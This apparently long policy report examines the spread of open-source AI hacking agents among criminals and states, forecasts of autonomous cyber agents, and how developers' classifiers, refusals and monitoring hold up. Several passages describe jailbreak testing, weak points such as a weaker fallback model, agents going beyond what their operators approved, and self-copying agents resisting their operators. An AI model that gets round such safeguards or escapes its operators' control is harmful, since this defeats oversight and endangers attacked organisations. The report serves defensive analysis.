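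HexStrike AI is an open-source program that connects language models to conventional testing tools. In 2025, soon after its release, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix equipment. Such posts show interest, but criminals often exaggerate what they have done. By November 2026, Censys had also found HexStrike AI on servers that ran ARTEX. This is firmer evidence that people use the two together, but it does not show that all of them are attackers.

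The other tool, Villager, came from a Chinese group called Cyberspike. The AI security company Straiker reported in September 2025 that users had downloaded it about 10,000 times in two months, and warned that attackers could widely adopt it, as they had Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool. Straiker based this warning on Villager's design and popularity, not on a known attack. The general warning soon became more credible because attackers were using ARTEX within a month of its release.

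### The argument over open publication

Supporters of open publication can argue, first, that it makes security testing cheaper. A small charity or town council may never be able to afford a team of professional testers, but it might be able to run a free agent with a cheap model. Students and junior testers can also learn by running and changing a real tool on their own machines.

Open code is also easier to check. A user can see what a tool does with a client's data, and defenders can run it against their own network to see which alarms it sets off. Researchers who know the code can recognise copies of it. ReversingLabs could group the renamed versions of ARTEX because they still shared a core, which would have been harder with a tool that only attackers had.

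David Shipley of Beauceron Security takes the opposite view in the company's *AI-powered attack kits go open source*. He calls it irresponsible to publish a tool as sophisticated and potentially harmful as CyberStrikeAI, and expects that many organisations will be unable to keep up with the attacks. But he also fears that lawmakers will overreact and harm good-faith research. He objects to releasing this kind of tool to everyone, which does not commit him to supporting a ban on building or studying one.

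The withdrawals partly test these arguments. They removed honest users' access to the official versions but left attackers with their copies. They may still have discouraged some casual newcomers, who now had to find a fork and decide whether to trust it. Censys published its count of ARTEX installations only in November, so there is no comparable figure from before the withdrawal to show whether adoption slowed.

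The withdrawals show that publication is very hard to reverse. A developer who plans to withdraw a tool if attackers misuse it is relying on a remedy that failed for both ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. The misuse of ARTEX went unreported for about seven weeks after the South Korean attacker's files first appeared online, so even a developer who responds within a day of the first report, as Autumn-27 did, may be far too late.

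If every developer releases a tool on the grounds that attackers would otherwise use another, attackers get more tools to choose from and more designs to borrow. Some users clearly had a choice, since Censys found at least 70 servers running both ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. Even a state that could build its own agent saves work by using a public one, and its attacks are harder to tell apart from those of criminals and hobbyists who use the same tool.

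A developer could also publish the research and a way of detecting the tool, but give the working agent only to testers whose identity and permission have been checked. Copies would probably leak, as they did with Cobalt Strike, but there would be fewer at first, and the owner would have a legal claim against those who spread them. Much of the value for teaching and scrutiny would survive, because universities and security companies are fairly easy to check. Small organisations would lose the most, because they most need cheap testing and are the hardest to vet in large numbers. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how many of them use such agents, and the public counts do not separate them from other users.

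### What tracing copies can show

Investigators can track the spread of a published agent by counting forks and downloads, comparing the code of different samples, or scanning the internet for the web page from which a user controls it. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that in early November Censys found 1,465 machines with an exposed ARTEX control page. About 650 belonged to two groups of identically configured machines, which leaves about 815 separate installations. The FBI later cited a figure of more than 1,600.

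| Trace | Count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forks of CyberStrikeAI on GitHub | More than 1,300 | Includes forks that nobody uses and misses ordinary downloads |
| Samples of ARTEX | 184 in 11 families | Shows how many versions exist, not how many people use them |
| Downloads of the backdoored ARTEX package | About 9,000 | Can include several downloads by one user |
| Exposed installations of that package | 62 | Misses installations on private networks |
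| Machines with an exposed ARTEX control page | 1,465 | Counts some groups of machines many times and misses private networks |

The backdoored package was downloaded about 145 times for every exposed installation. Neither the download count nor the number of exposed installations is a good estimate of how many people used it, because some people may have downloaded it repeatedly or tried it once and deleted it, while others may have kept it behind a firewall.

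Counts of different tools do not show a trend either. *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Shadowserver, a non-profit that monitors internet threats, found about 4,200 exposed AI hacking tools worldwide by the end of November. That total covers more than one tool, so it does not show that the number of exposed ARTEX installations nearly tripled in a month. Earlier that month, Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable installations of PentAGI alone.

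These figures are good evidence that the tools spread well beyond their authors and remained in use after the withdrawals. Counting the private installations that scans miss would only strengthen that conclusion. The figures are much weaker evidence of who the users are. Censys found that 155 of the 1,465 machines, or about 11%, also ran at least one tool common in cyberattacks, such as Cobalt Strike. Authorised testers use Cobalt Strike too, and an attacker may keep other tools on a separate server, so the number of attackers could be higher or lower than 155.

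Even full access to an attacker's server may not reveal who operates it. In the Japanese campaign, TrendAI had logs, target lists and command histories but still named no operator. CrowdStrike could name Vapor Panda only because it had evidence beyond the copy of ARTEX. A spy service that kept its control page off the public internet would not appear in the scans.

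## What monitoring data and forecasts say about spread among states

Scans for exposed copies of ARTEX show that the tool has spread widely, but they seldom show which governments use it. Google has broader data from investigating attacks, and Anthropic has data on the accounts it has banned. Neither company sorts attackers by how capable their country's hackers already were, so the data are only indirect evidence of diffusion, the spread of a capability from the few who first had it to many others. Several forecasters have tried to work out what would happen if many more states had such agents.

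### Google's count of zero-days

Google counted an average of 11 exploited zero-days a month between January and August 2026, up from eight a month in 2025, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) puts the count for August alone at 22.

The eight-month average of 11 zero-days a month includes 22 in August. The other 66 were exploited from January to July, at an average of about 9.4 a month, which is only slightly above the 2025 level. The count then more than doubled in August. One month cannot establish a trend, especially since attackers sometimes combine several zero-days in one attack.

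The 2026 figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). In its review of 2025, the group counted a vulnerability as a zero-day if someone maliciously exploited it before a public patch existed. It combined its own research with public reports it considered reliable, and warned that the numbers could change as investigators discovered past incidents.

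Every zero-day in the 2025 review had a patch by the time Google published the review. The review therefore left out flaws that only the attacker knew about, which a careful spy service would value most. It also counts vulnerabilities rather than attackers, so a flaw counts once whether one state exploits it or ten do.

Google's wider count includes flaws that attackers exploited only after disclosure. The last row below is the total minus the zero-days, assuming the total includes all of them.

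| Exploited vulnerabilities, monthly average | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws already known | About 2.5 | About 7 |

Known flaws account for roughly 4.5 of the 7.5 extra vulnerabilities a month, though this estimate is imprecise because the averages are rounded. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the researchers as attributing the increase to fast exploitation of serious known flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The figures support a weaker claim, because zero-days still make up a substantial part of the rise.

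### Why more zero-days need not mean more AI use

A count of zero-days does not show how attackers found the flaws or wrote the exploits. Larsen's *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* reports that Google identified one zero-day exploit that it believes someone developed with AI's help. It was the first such case Google had found, and the user was a criminal.

Experienced groups can obtain zero-days without AI. In August 2026 Check Point reported that Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, had used fake job offers and a Windows zero-day against defence organisations, including some in France and Germany. This method does not require an AI agent. CERT-EU included the case in its summary of that month's threats.

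Defenders' use of AI can also raise the count. If a software maker uses an agent to find and fix a flaw, and investigators then discover that a spy had been exploiting it for a year, the number of known zero-days rises even though the spy has changed nothing. Attackers also have a reason to use hoarded flaws sooner if they expect defenders' agents to find them. Google's figures cannot separate these effects from an increase in attackers' abilities.

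Other counts for the same period differ. Brinqa, a security company, reports that attackers were already exploiting only one of the roughly 400 flaws Microsoft fixed in August, two of the 570 it fixed in July and none of those it fixed in May. These figures cover only Microsoft's products. Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) lists 73 high-impact vulnerabilities that organisations should fix first, 14% fewer than in July. Recorded Future counted urgent vulnerabilities rather than zero-days, so its figures do not contradict Google's, but they are a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the August data.

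The zero-day count can also omit attacks in which AI mattered a great deal. It excludes exploit_agent's attacks on patched flaws and Storm-0940's use of stolen credentials.

Defensive agents can also contribute to attacks in a way that the count does not separate out. An AI agent from Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which was disclosed in February 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days and five more within a week. The attackers needed only the disclosure and enough victims who had not installed the fix, not a copy of Hacktron's agent.

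Half the flaws Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this mostly reflects where researchers point their agents. It also believes public records understate AI's share of discoveries, because they have no standard label for AI-found flaws and cloud companies often fix these flaws without registering them.

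### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

Anthropic has more direct evidence of how attackers use AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using Claude for malicious hacking. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. The researchers summarised each user's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques.

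They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. An account can therefore score fairly high without a known victim. The score measures how much concern an account deserves and doesn't indicate whether an attack worked.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. But they also saw more requests for help from users who were already inside a network, which they take as a sign that users' behaviour changed too.

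Most users still wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The 6.5% figure may be out of date, because the study ended four months before the release of ARTEX, which state-linked groups have used to move within victims' networks.

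The study's most useful result on diffusion is that a user's technical skill, as Anthropic judged it, had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score. Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. This fits the idea that AI makes a hacker's own skill matter less. However, the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, and including experts who hid their purpose well might have changed the result.

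Guru and colleagues also left out banned accounts with too little detail to analyse, and their data cannot include anyone who used only another company's model or an open-weight one. They anonymised the data, so readers cannot compare countries.

GTG-1002, the Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Its advantage was its scaffold, which only a group with capable engineers could build in 2025. Since July 2026, groups have been able to download ARTEX instead, so an ability that once distinguished a strong state's hackers is now much easier to get.

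### Attackers with fewer resources

Google addressed diffusion more directly in a September 2026 report, which Townsend (2026) covers in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. According to CyberInsider, the findings came from incidents that Google's Mandiant division investigated, groups that Google tracks, and activity that its platforms' defences detected. In one case, a financially motivated attacker used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft campaign in under six hours.

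That case shows how quickly a criminal can now try to attack many targets. It is weak evidence that a poorly resourced government could match a strong one, because mass theft of credentials is much easier than staying inside a defended ministry's network for a year.

Google's sources also miss many victims. An organisation that cannot afford outside investigators may never find out how an intruder got in, and Google sees less activity on networks that do not use its products. Ministries in poorer countries are often in both positions, and they are likely targets for a neighbouring state that has only recently gained the ability to attack.

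In IT Pro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says that every group now uses AI to some extent and has benefited from it. If he is right, counting the groups that use AI will soon be pointless, and researchers will need to measure how much it helps each one.

Google mostly names established cyber powers. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* summarises findings from May 2026 on groups linked to China, North Korea and Russia. The Chinese and North Korean groups showed particular interest in using AI to find and exploit flaws. But researchers have followed these countries' hackers for years and would recognise them more easily than hackers from a newcomer state.

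### Forecasts of fully autonomous attackers

In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a report on what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article by the same authors, defines these as systems that can independently run a whole campaign of a kind that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. The article's example is a theft that came to light in 2015, in which Chinese intelligence spent several months stealing the security-clearance files of millions of US government employees.

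One forecast is that highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) could be technically feasible before 2030 if current trends continue. The forecast draws on tests by Irregular, in which leading models' success rate on expert-level hacking challenges rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to 60% by late autumn. Models have improved further since then, but the trend on short challenges may not hold for campaigns that last months.

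A year earlier, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) had made a related forecast. A MAICA is a fully autonomous agent that plans and carries out cyber operations for a military. Dubber and Lazar argued that specialised AI tools could already handle nearly every stage of an attack separately, so the main remaining work was to combine them. They thought the tools were weakest at the last stage, in which the agent decides how to achieve its purpose inside the victim's network.

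The events of 2026 support their point about joining tools together. According to Microsoft, ARTEX introduced no new attack techniques, yet experienced groups adopted it within months. Attacks also quickly became more autonomous. In April, Google had not yet seen fully agentic attacks in wide use on a mass scale, according to *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026). By November, Google was reporting on exploit_agent, which needed no person during an intrusion.

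No reported attack has yet met the definition of a HACCA. The exploit_agent system attacked only known flaws in popular web software, and a person still had to guide the agents in Vapor Panda's more demanding espionage. A HACCA would have to work as independently as exploit_agent on operations as demanding as Vapor Panda's, and keep going for months.

### What diffusion changes for different states

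Forecasters agree most about how agents would affect the scale of attacks. A Just Security article cites an analysis of Russian cyber operations in Ukraine by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Within weeks of the 2022 invasion, the attacks became much cruder because Russia had used up its prepared resources and had too few skilled people to replace them quickly. Agents would ease that kind of shortage.

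How much a state benefits from agents depends on its starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that one operator can run one intrusion at a time without agents and ten with them. A service with 1,000 operators would go from 1,000 simultaneous intrusions to 10,000, and one with 20 operators would go from 20 to 200. The large service would still run 50 times as many, but the small one could run as many as 200 operators could without agents, which would be a serious change for its neighbours.

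The gap would narrow if the large service ran out of worthwhile targets or analysts to read what it stole. With only 2,000 such targets, for instance, its lead would fall from 50 times to 10 times.

#### States that already had strong hackers

China and Russia already have exploits and years of knowledge about their targets. Agents let them use these against organisations that were previously not worth an expert's time, such as small suppliers or the ministries of minor countries. Vapor Panda's growing list of targets fits this pattern.

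The 2026 evidence on these states is fairly good. The five Chinese and North Korean groups on Microsoft's list of ARTEX users gained more in volume and speed than in new abilities. This is still dangerous for defenders, because the groups can now attack organisations that used to be too unimportant to attract state hackers, and these may have no security staff.

#### States in the middle

A state with middling cyber capability has some trained hackers but few people who can write exploits. It is well placed to benefit from agents because its staff can direct them and recognise their mistakes. Agents that turn published fixes into exploits would help such a state most, because it could then attack anyone slow to update without having to discover flaws itself.

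Google's data are consistent with this but do not confirm it. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates as high risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026, about four times as many per month. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and disclosures. The published totals do not show how many of these attackers worked for middling states, or for any state.

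Iran may be the clearest case of a middling state experimenting with AI. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) lists it among the states whose hackers misused Google's Gemini model for work such as reconnaissance and phishing. North Korea is harder to classify because its economy is small, but its hackers had zero-days and carried out large thefts before ARTEX existed. It therefore resembles the strong states more than its wealth would suggest.

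#### States with few hackers

The spread of autonomous agents could make the greatest difference to states that can barely carry out cyberattacks today. Csernatoni and Pawlak, who study cyber policy at Carnegie Europe, think such states may increasingly be able to carry out sophisticated intrusions with a few operators and powerful agents. They add that the 2025 campaign that used Claude was not evidence of full "democratization", because the attackers already worked for a highly capable state.

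No report of state use of ARTEX names a government without established hackers. This is weaker evidence than it appears that the tool has not spread to such governments, because investigators recognise state groups by comparing an intrusion with earlier ones, and a new group has none. A small state's first campaign with a public tool would look much like crime, and a report might attribute it to an unknown actor.

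Even before agents, weak states could catch up by buying spyware, including exploits, from commercial surveillance companies. Customers of these companies have often been governments with little hacking talent of their own. In 2025, for the first time since Google began tracking zero-days, it attributed more of them to such vendors than to traditional state-backed groups, according to an article on longform.social. VPN Central's *Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, with enterprise targets rising fast* reports that at least ten were attributed to Chinese espionage groups, the most active state users.

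A free agent costs less than commercial spyware and involves no vendor that might refuse a sale or leak its customer list. But commercial spyware usually comes with working exploits and technical support, so a government with no experienced hackers might still prefer to buy it, at least for spying on individuals' phones. Agents would add more capability for attacks on whole networks, where the intruder has to adapt to what it finds.

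### Weaker attribution

Csernatoni and Pawlak expect agents to make attribution harder, though not impossible. Thousands of agents can act for one person with no outward sign connecting them, and a model can produce misleading clues. Their example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million agent accounts, nearly 90 each on average.

Sharing the same tools has a similar effect. Suppose investigators consider two states equally likely to have carried out an intrusion. State A uses a particular tool in 80% of its operations and state B uses it in 10%. Finding the tool raises the probability that A was responsible from 50% to about 89%, which is 0.8 divided by 0.9. If B also starts using the tool in 80% of its operations, finding it leaves the probability at 50%. These figures are invented, but ARTEX has become weaker evidence of who was responsible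 as more groups have adopted it.

Evidence from 2026 on whether agents make attribution harder is mixed. Researchers could not name a state behind exploit_agent or the CyberStrikeAI campaign in Japan, even though they had access to the attackers' servers. In Vapor Panda's case, the agents made attribution easier because the operator left the agents' transcripts exposed. It is therefore reasonable to predict that agents will make disciplined groups harder to identify, but this has not been true of all other groups.

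Small states would gain most from uncertainty about who attacked, since they have more to fear from retaliation. Larger states often accept being named as the attacker. China, for example, has continued its espionage despite years of public accusations.

### Escalation

Rival states have hacked each other for decades without much escalation. The Just Security article attributes this partly to human operators, who calibrate each attack and can pause or abandon it. The article raises the concern that HACCAs will make attacks on military systems more frequent and will fail in ways that nobody understands well, though it does not expect them to make states want escalation. If an agent spread into a network connected with nuclear command, the other side might think a nuclear strike was being prepared and have little time to check.

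Dubber and Lazar describe a more deliberate danger, that a state might build a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills its leaders or cuts off its communications. The name comes from Cold War ideas for automatic nuclear retaliation. They think such a system would appeal to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons, and would target electricity, fuel and water because threatening civilians is the strongest deterrent. They also expect states to deploy such systems before testing them properly, for fear of falling behind.

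The dead hand deters only if the enemy believes the threat, and a state cannot easily prove that its hidden access to a power grid still works without revealing the access, which the enemy could then close. A nuclear power can test or display a missile without making it useless. The argument is therefore less convincing for small powers than it first seems, although a government could still build a system that deters no one.

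The spread of these agents also brings third parties into existing rivalries. If a small state's agent broke into a nuclear power's military network, the victim might blame its main rival, especially if the rival also used the same public tool. That mistake could lead to escalation even if the agent were not very sophisticated.

The events of 2026 have barely tested these predictions. The publicly reported state-linked campaigns with ARTEX were mainly espionage, which governments have long tolerated from their rivals. The Just Security article notes that US cyber operations supported military action in Iran and Venezuela. This shows how much states value such operations in a conflict, but not that agents cause conflicts. Nuclear escalation would be so rare that a year without it is almost no evidence about its probability.

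### Losing control of a released agent

According to an article in Just Security, an operator could lose control of an agent if a design flaw made it drift from its objective, an enemy took it over, or several agents interacted in ways nobody foresaw. The article adds that a system built to survive an enemy's defences would be well equipped to resist its own operator.

According to Dubber and Lazar, the crucial difference between a cyber agent and an armed robot is that the agent can copy itself. An out-of-control robot eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but to stop an agent that had copied itself to machines in many countries, defenders would have to find every copy. The agent might also split a model among several machines and keep spare copies of the pieces elsewhere, so that the network could recover if it lost some machines. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that slow connections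 between distant machines would limit such a network, but they regard this as an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years.

Some analysts argue that autonomous cyber agents are less fragile than critics claim, because software agents work with well-defined protocols and do not have to interpret camera images or rough terrain. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 could not adapt, yet they spread worldwide and together did more than $14 billion in damage. These analysts also argue that defenders might not notice such large models being copied, because companies have repeatedly missed thefts of hundreds of gigabytes.

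The comparison with 2017 supports only part of the argument. WannaCry and NotPetya were small programs that ran on ordinary computers, while a capable model needs expensive hardware. An agent that used a hosted model would stop working if the developer closed the account. The scenario therefore depends on open-weight or stolen models that run well on the machines an agent can capture. It would become more likely if models became smaller and cheaper to run.

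Related accidents happened in 2026, though on a much smaller scale. AISI's test agents acted against real people and organisations without approval. The Record reported in September that, according to Google, Gemini had breached three companies during a security test. Both cases show that an agent can go beyond what its operators intended, but not that one could copy itself across the internet and resist removal.

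A state with few experts may be especially likely to have such an accident, because it would have fewer people to test an agent before release and might depend on foreign code it did not fully understand. Dubber and Lazar also warn governments against giving these agents to proxy groups, which may lack the discipline to contain them.

### The case for scepticism

Sceptics can point to the limited effects of past cyberattacks. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. To do lasting damage, an attacker must usually keep attacking or destroy physical equipment, which requires detailed knowledge of the particular plant. An agent that can break into an office network can't necessarily do this. If the most a small state can do is cut off a city's power for a few hours, the spread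 of these agents may change the balance of power very little.

Sceptics can also argue that code was never the scarcest resource. The number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month more than doubled between January and August 2026, from 5,045 to 10,740, but attackers exploited only about one in 431 of those disclosed that year. If a lack of usable flaws had been holding attackers back, one might expect exploitation to have risen at a similar rate. States also need access to the right network, an understanding of how the target works, and people who can judge which stolen documents matter. Vapor Panda used keys from an old file, rather than a new exploit, to read a Greek government body's mail.

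According to Google, current agent frameworks also "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra showed gains at breaking into systems but not at evading detection. A newly equipped state might therefore soon lose the access its agents gain and reveal its intentions.

These arguments are most convincing about sabotage. Espionage has more lasting effects, because a government cannot make a stolen document secret again the way engineers can restore power. The security-clearance files taken from the US government remained useful to China long after the intruders had left. Some sabotage also has lasting costs, as NotPetya showed.

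The rate of exploitation may also be low because most disclosed flaws are of little use to an attacker. The total number of disclosed flaws can therefore double without doubling the number worth exploiting. The average number of exploited vulnerabilities did rise by about 70% between 2025 and the first eight months of 2026, a substantial increase but much smaller than some headlines suggested.

Access and knowledge are stronger limits, but AI may ease them too. According to Just Security, small models on hacked machines will probably read documents and pick out the most valuable. This would help a state with few analysts if the models could recognise the information its government wanted. But an agent cannot easily replace a human source inside a ministry or years of familiarity with a rival's military.

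An agent's noise gives it away only if the target is monitoring its network. A well-defended ministry may catch a fast agent in minutes, while a small water company may not notice it for months. Google also expects agents to become stealthier as models improve. The sceptical case is strong for attacks by states new to cyberattacks on well-defended targets, but weaker for attacks on the many organisations that have neither monitoring nor a security team.

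## How well developers' and operators' safeguards work

The people who supply and run a defensive agent partly determine how much a state-linked group can gain from it. A model's developer can block requests or close accounts, a toolmaker can limit what the agent will attack, and the organisation running the agent can restrict what it is allowed to do on the network. These safeguards all depend on who controls the computer they run on, so they are strongest on hosted models and weakest in downloaded code.

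### The same request from a tester and an attacker

A penetration tester and an intruder may both ask a model to write an exploit for a particular server. In an account of Fable 5's safeguards published after the model's return in July 2026, Anthropic says that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The request alone doesn't prove either of these, and attackers have posed as authorised testers.

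Developers can train a model to be more suspicious, but it will then also turn away more honest testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the underlying model is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. Partly for this reason, developers no longer leave the decision to the model alone, and they add separate filters and check customers' identities.

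### Trained refusals

The simplest safeguard is to train the model to decline harmful requests. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its extra filters or safety instructions, using single requests from 16 areas of misuse. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. It gave some help with about one harmful request in 19, although Anthropic grades these answers strictly and the test covered far more than hacking.

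Refusals cause honest users little trouble, but they are less reliable over long tasks. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation. An agent may exchange hundreds of messages with its scaffold during one intrusion, so even occasional lapses could help an attacker. Refusals are weakest in open-weight models, because anyone who has the parameters can retrain the model to comply.

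### Safeguard classifiers

A safeguard classifier is a separate automated filter that flags or blocks requests and answers it classifies as harmful. Fable 5.1 filters conversations in two stages. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags those related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and its result and the detector's together determine whether to block them. On most interfaces, the older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked request instead.

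Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
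| Low-risk dual use | Listing publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Most of a penetration-testing agent's work falls in the second category, and most of a response agent's work falls in the fourth. This fits the earlier conclusion that response agents are harder to repurpose. Anthropic has since moved one boundary by letting any user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. Searching compiled programs is still restricted because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source.

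The classifiers work well against people who don't try to get around them. In Anthropic's tests at the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, they stopped the model from making any progress on tasks that measure attack skills.

Tests by determined attackers are more informative. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. An external bug bounty, which pays people who find such weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

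Anthropic also hired outside testers for Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers obtained one by also using a less capable model, which Anthropic expects could have produced comparable results unaided. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan got useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

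These are good results, but 74 hours is only about two weeks' work for one person. An intelligence service could assign a team for months and would not report what it found. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Its stated goal is to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that its staff can notice them before attackers can use them widely.

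The fallback model, Opus 4.8, is another weak point. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. An attacker whom the classifier catches may therefore still get help from Opus 4.8, which is capable despite its weaker hacking skills. Anthropic could refuse such requests outright, but then honest users whose requests were wrongly blocked would get no answer.

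### The classifier added in July 2026

Anthropic added another classifier when Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after a suspension prompted by US export controls. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases.

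That figure applies to one known technique, so it is not an estimate of how many attacks the classifier stops. The technique also provided little that weaker models could not. Anthropic found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

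Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It sent those requests to Opus 4.8, so a programmer fixing a crash could get an answer from a weaker model, with a notice explaining the switch.

The episode led Anthropic to propose a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 on the basis of four questions:

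- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other answers. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious, but it would now score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

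By this standard, leaks from hosted models will matter less as open-weight models catch up. The approach is sensible, although Anthropic benefits from a scale that makes most failures of its own safeguards look minor.

### What the filters cost defenders

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Even an accurate filter can inconvenience many honest users, because attackers are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of a million sessions are attacks, and that a classifier catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other sessions. It would stop 99 attacks and interrupt about 10,000 honest sessions. The problem gets worse when a developer deliberately blocks borderline requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

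Paddo gives a rare measurement of how much safeguards hinder legitimate work. In Anthropic's results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The two have the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

The filters also make outside evaluation harder. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Buyers and governments then have to rely more on the developer's own results.

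Fable 5.1 made fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 at launch, though still more than Opus 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests of Fable 5.2 showed about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1. This drop could mean that the filter makes fewer mistakes or that it lets more attacks through. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean fewer mistakes. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing.

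### Monitoring and account bans

Classifiers screen each conversation as it happens, and monitoring is used to find patterns across many conversations. The two work best together because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. They will also leave about 99 blocked requests, which an investigator may notice.

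Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days so that it can find attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic says it logs staff access to this data, doesn't use it to train models and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. If a spy spread a campaign over many months, investigators might have only part of the record.

The 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are the best public evidence that monitoring finds attackers, but they do not show what share of attackers it finds. Anthropic used the results to extend its filters to behaviour associated with the riskiest accounts. Guru and colleagues also describe work on detecting agents that carry out several stages of an attack by themselves, a behaviour that existing catalogues of attack techniques cover poorly.

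Bans are better at interrupting a campaign than at keeping a state-linked group away from AI. A ban usually comes after some harm has been done. GTG-1002, for example, compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries before Anthropic stopped it. A banned attacker can also open another account, switch to another company's model, or use stolen keys, as Amazon found some ARTEX users doing.

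Monitoring reduces customers' privacy. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their confidential test questions because of the 30-day rule. Security companies have a similar reason for caution because their requests may contain details of clients' unfixed vulnerabilities.

### Project Glasswing

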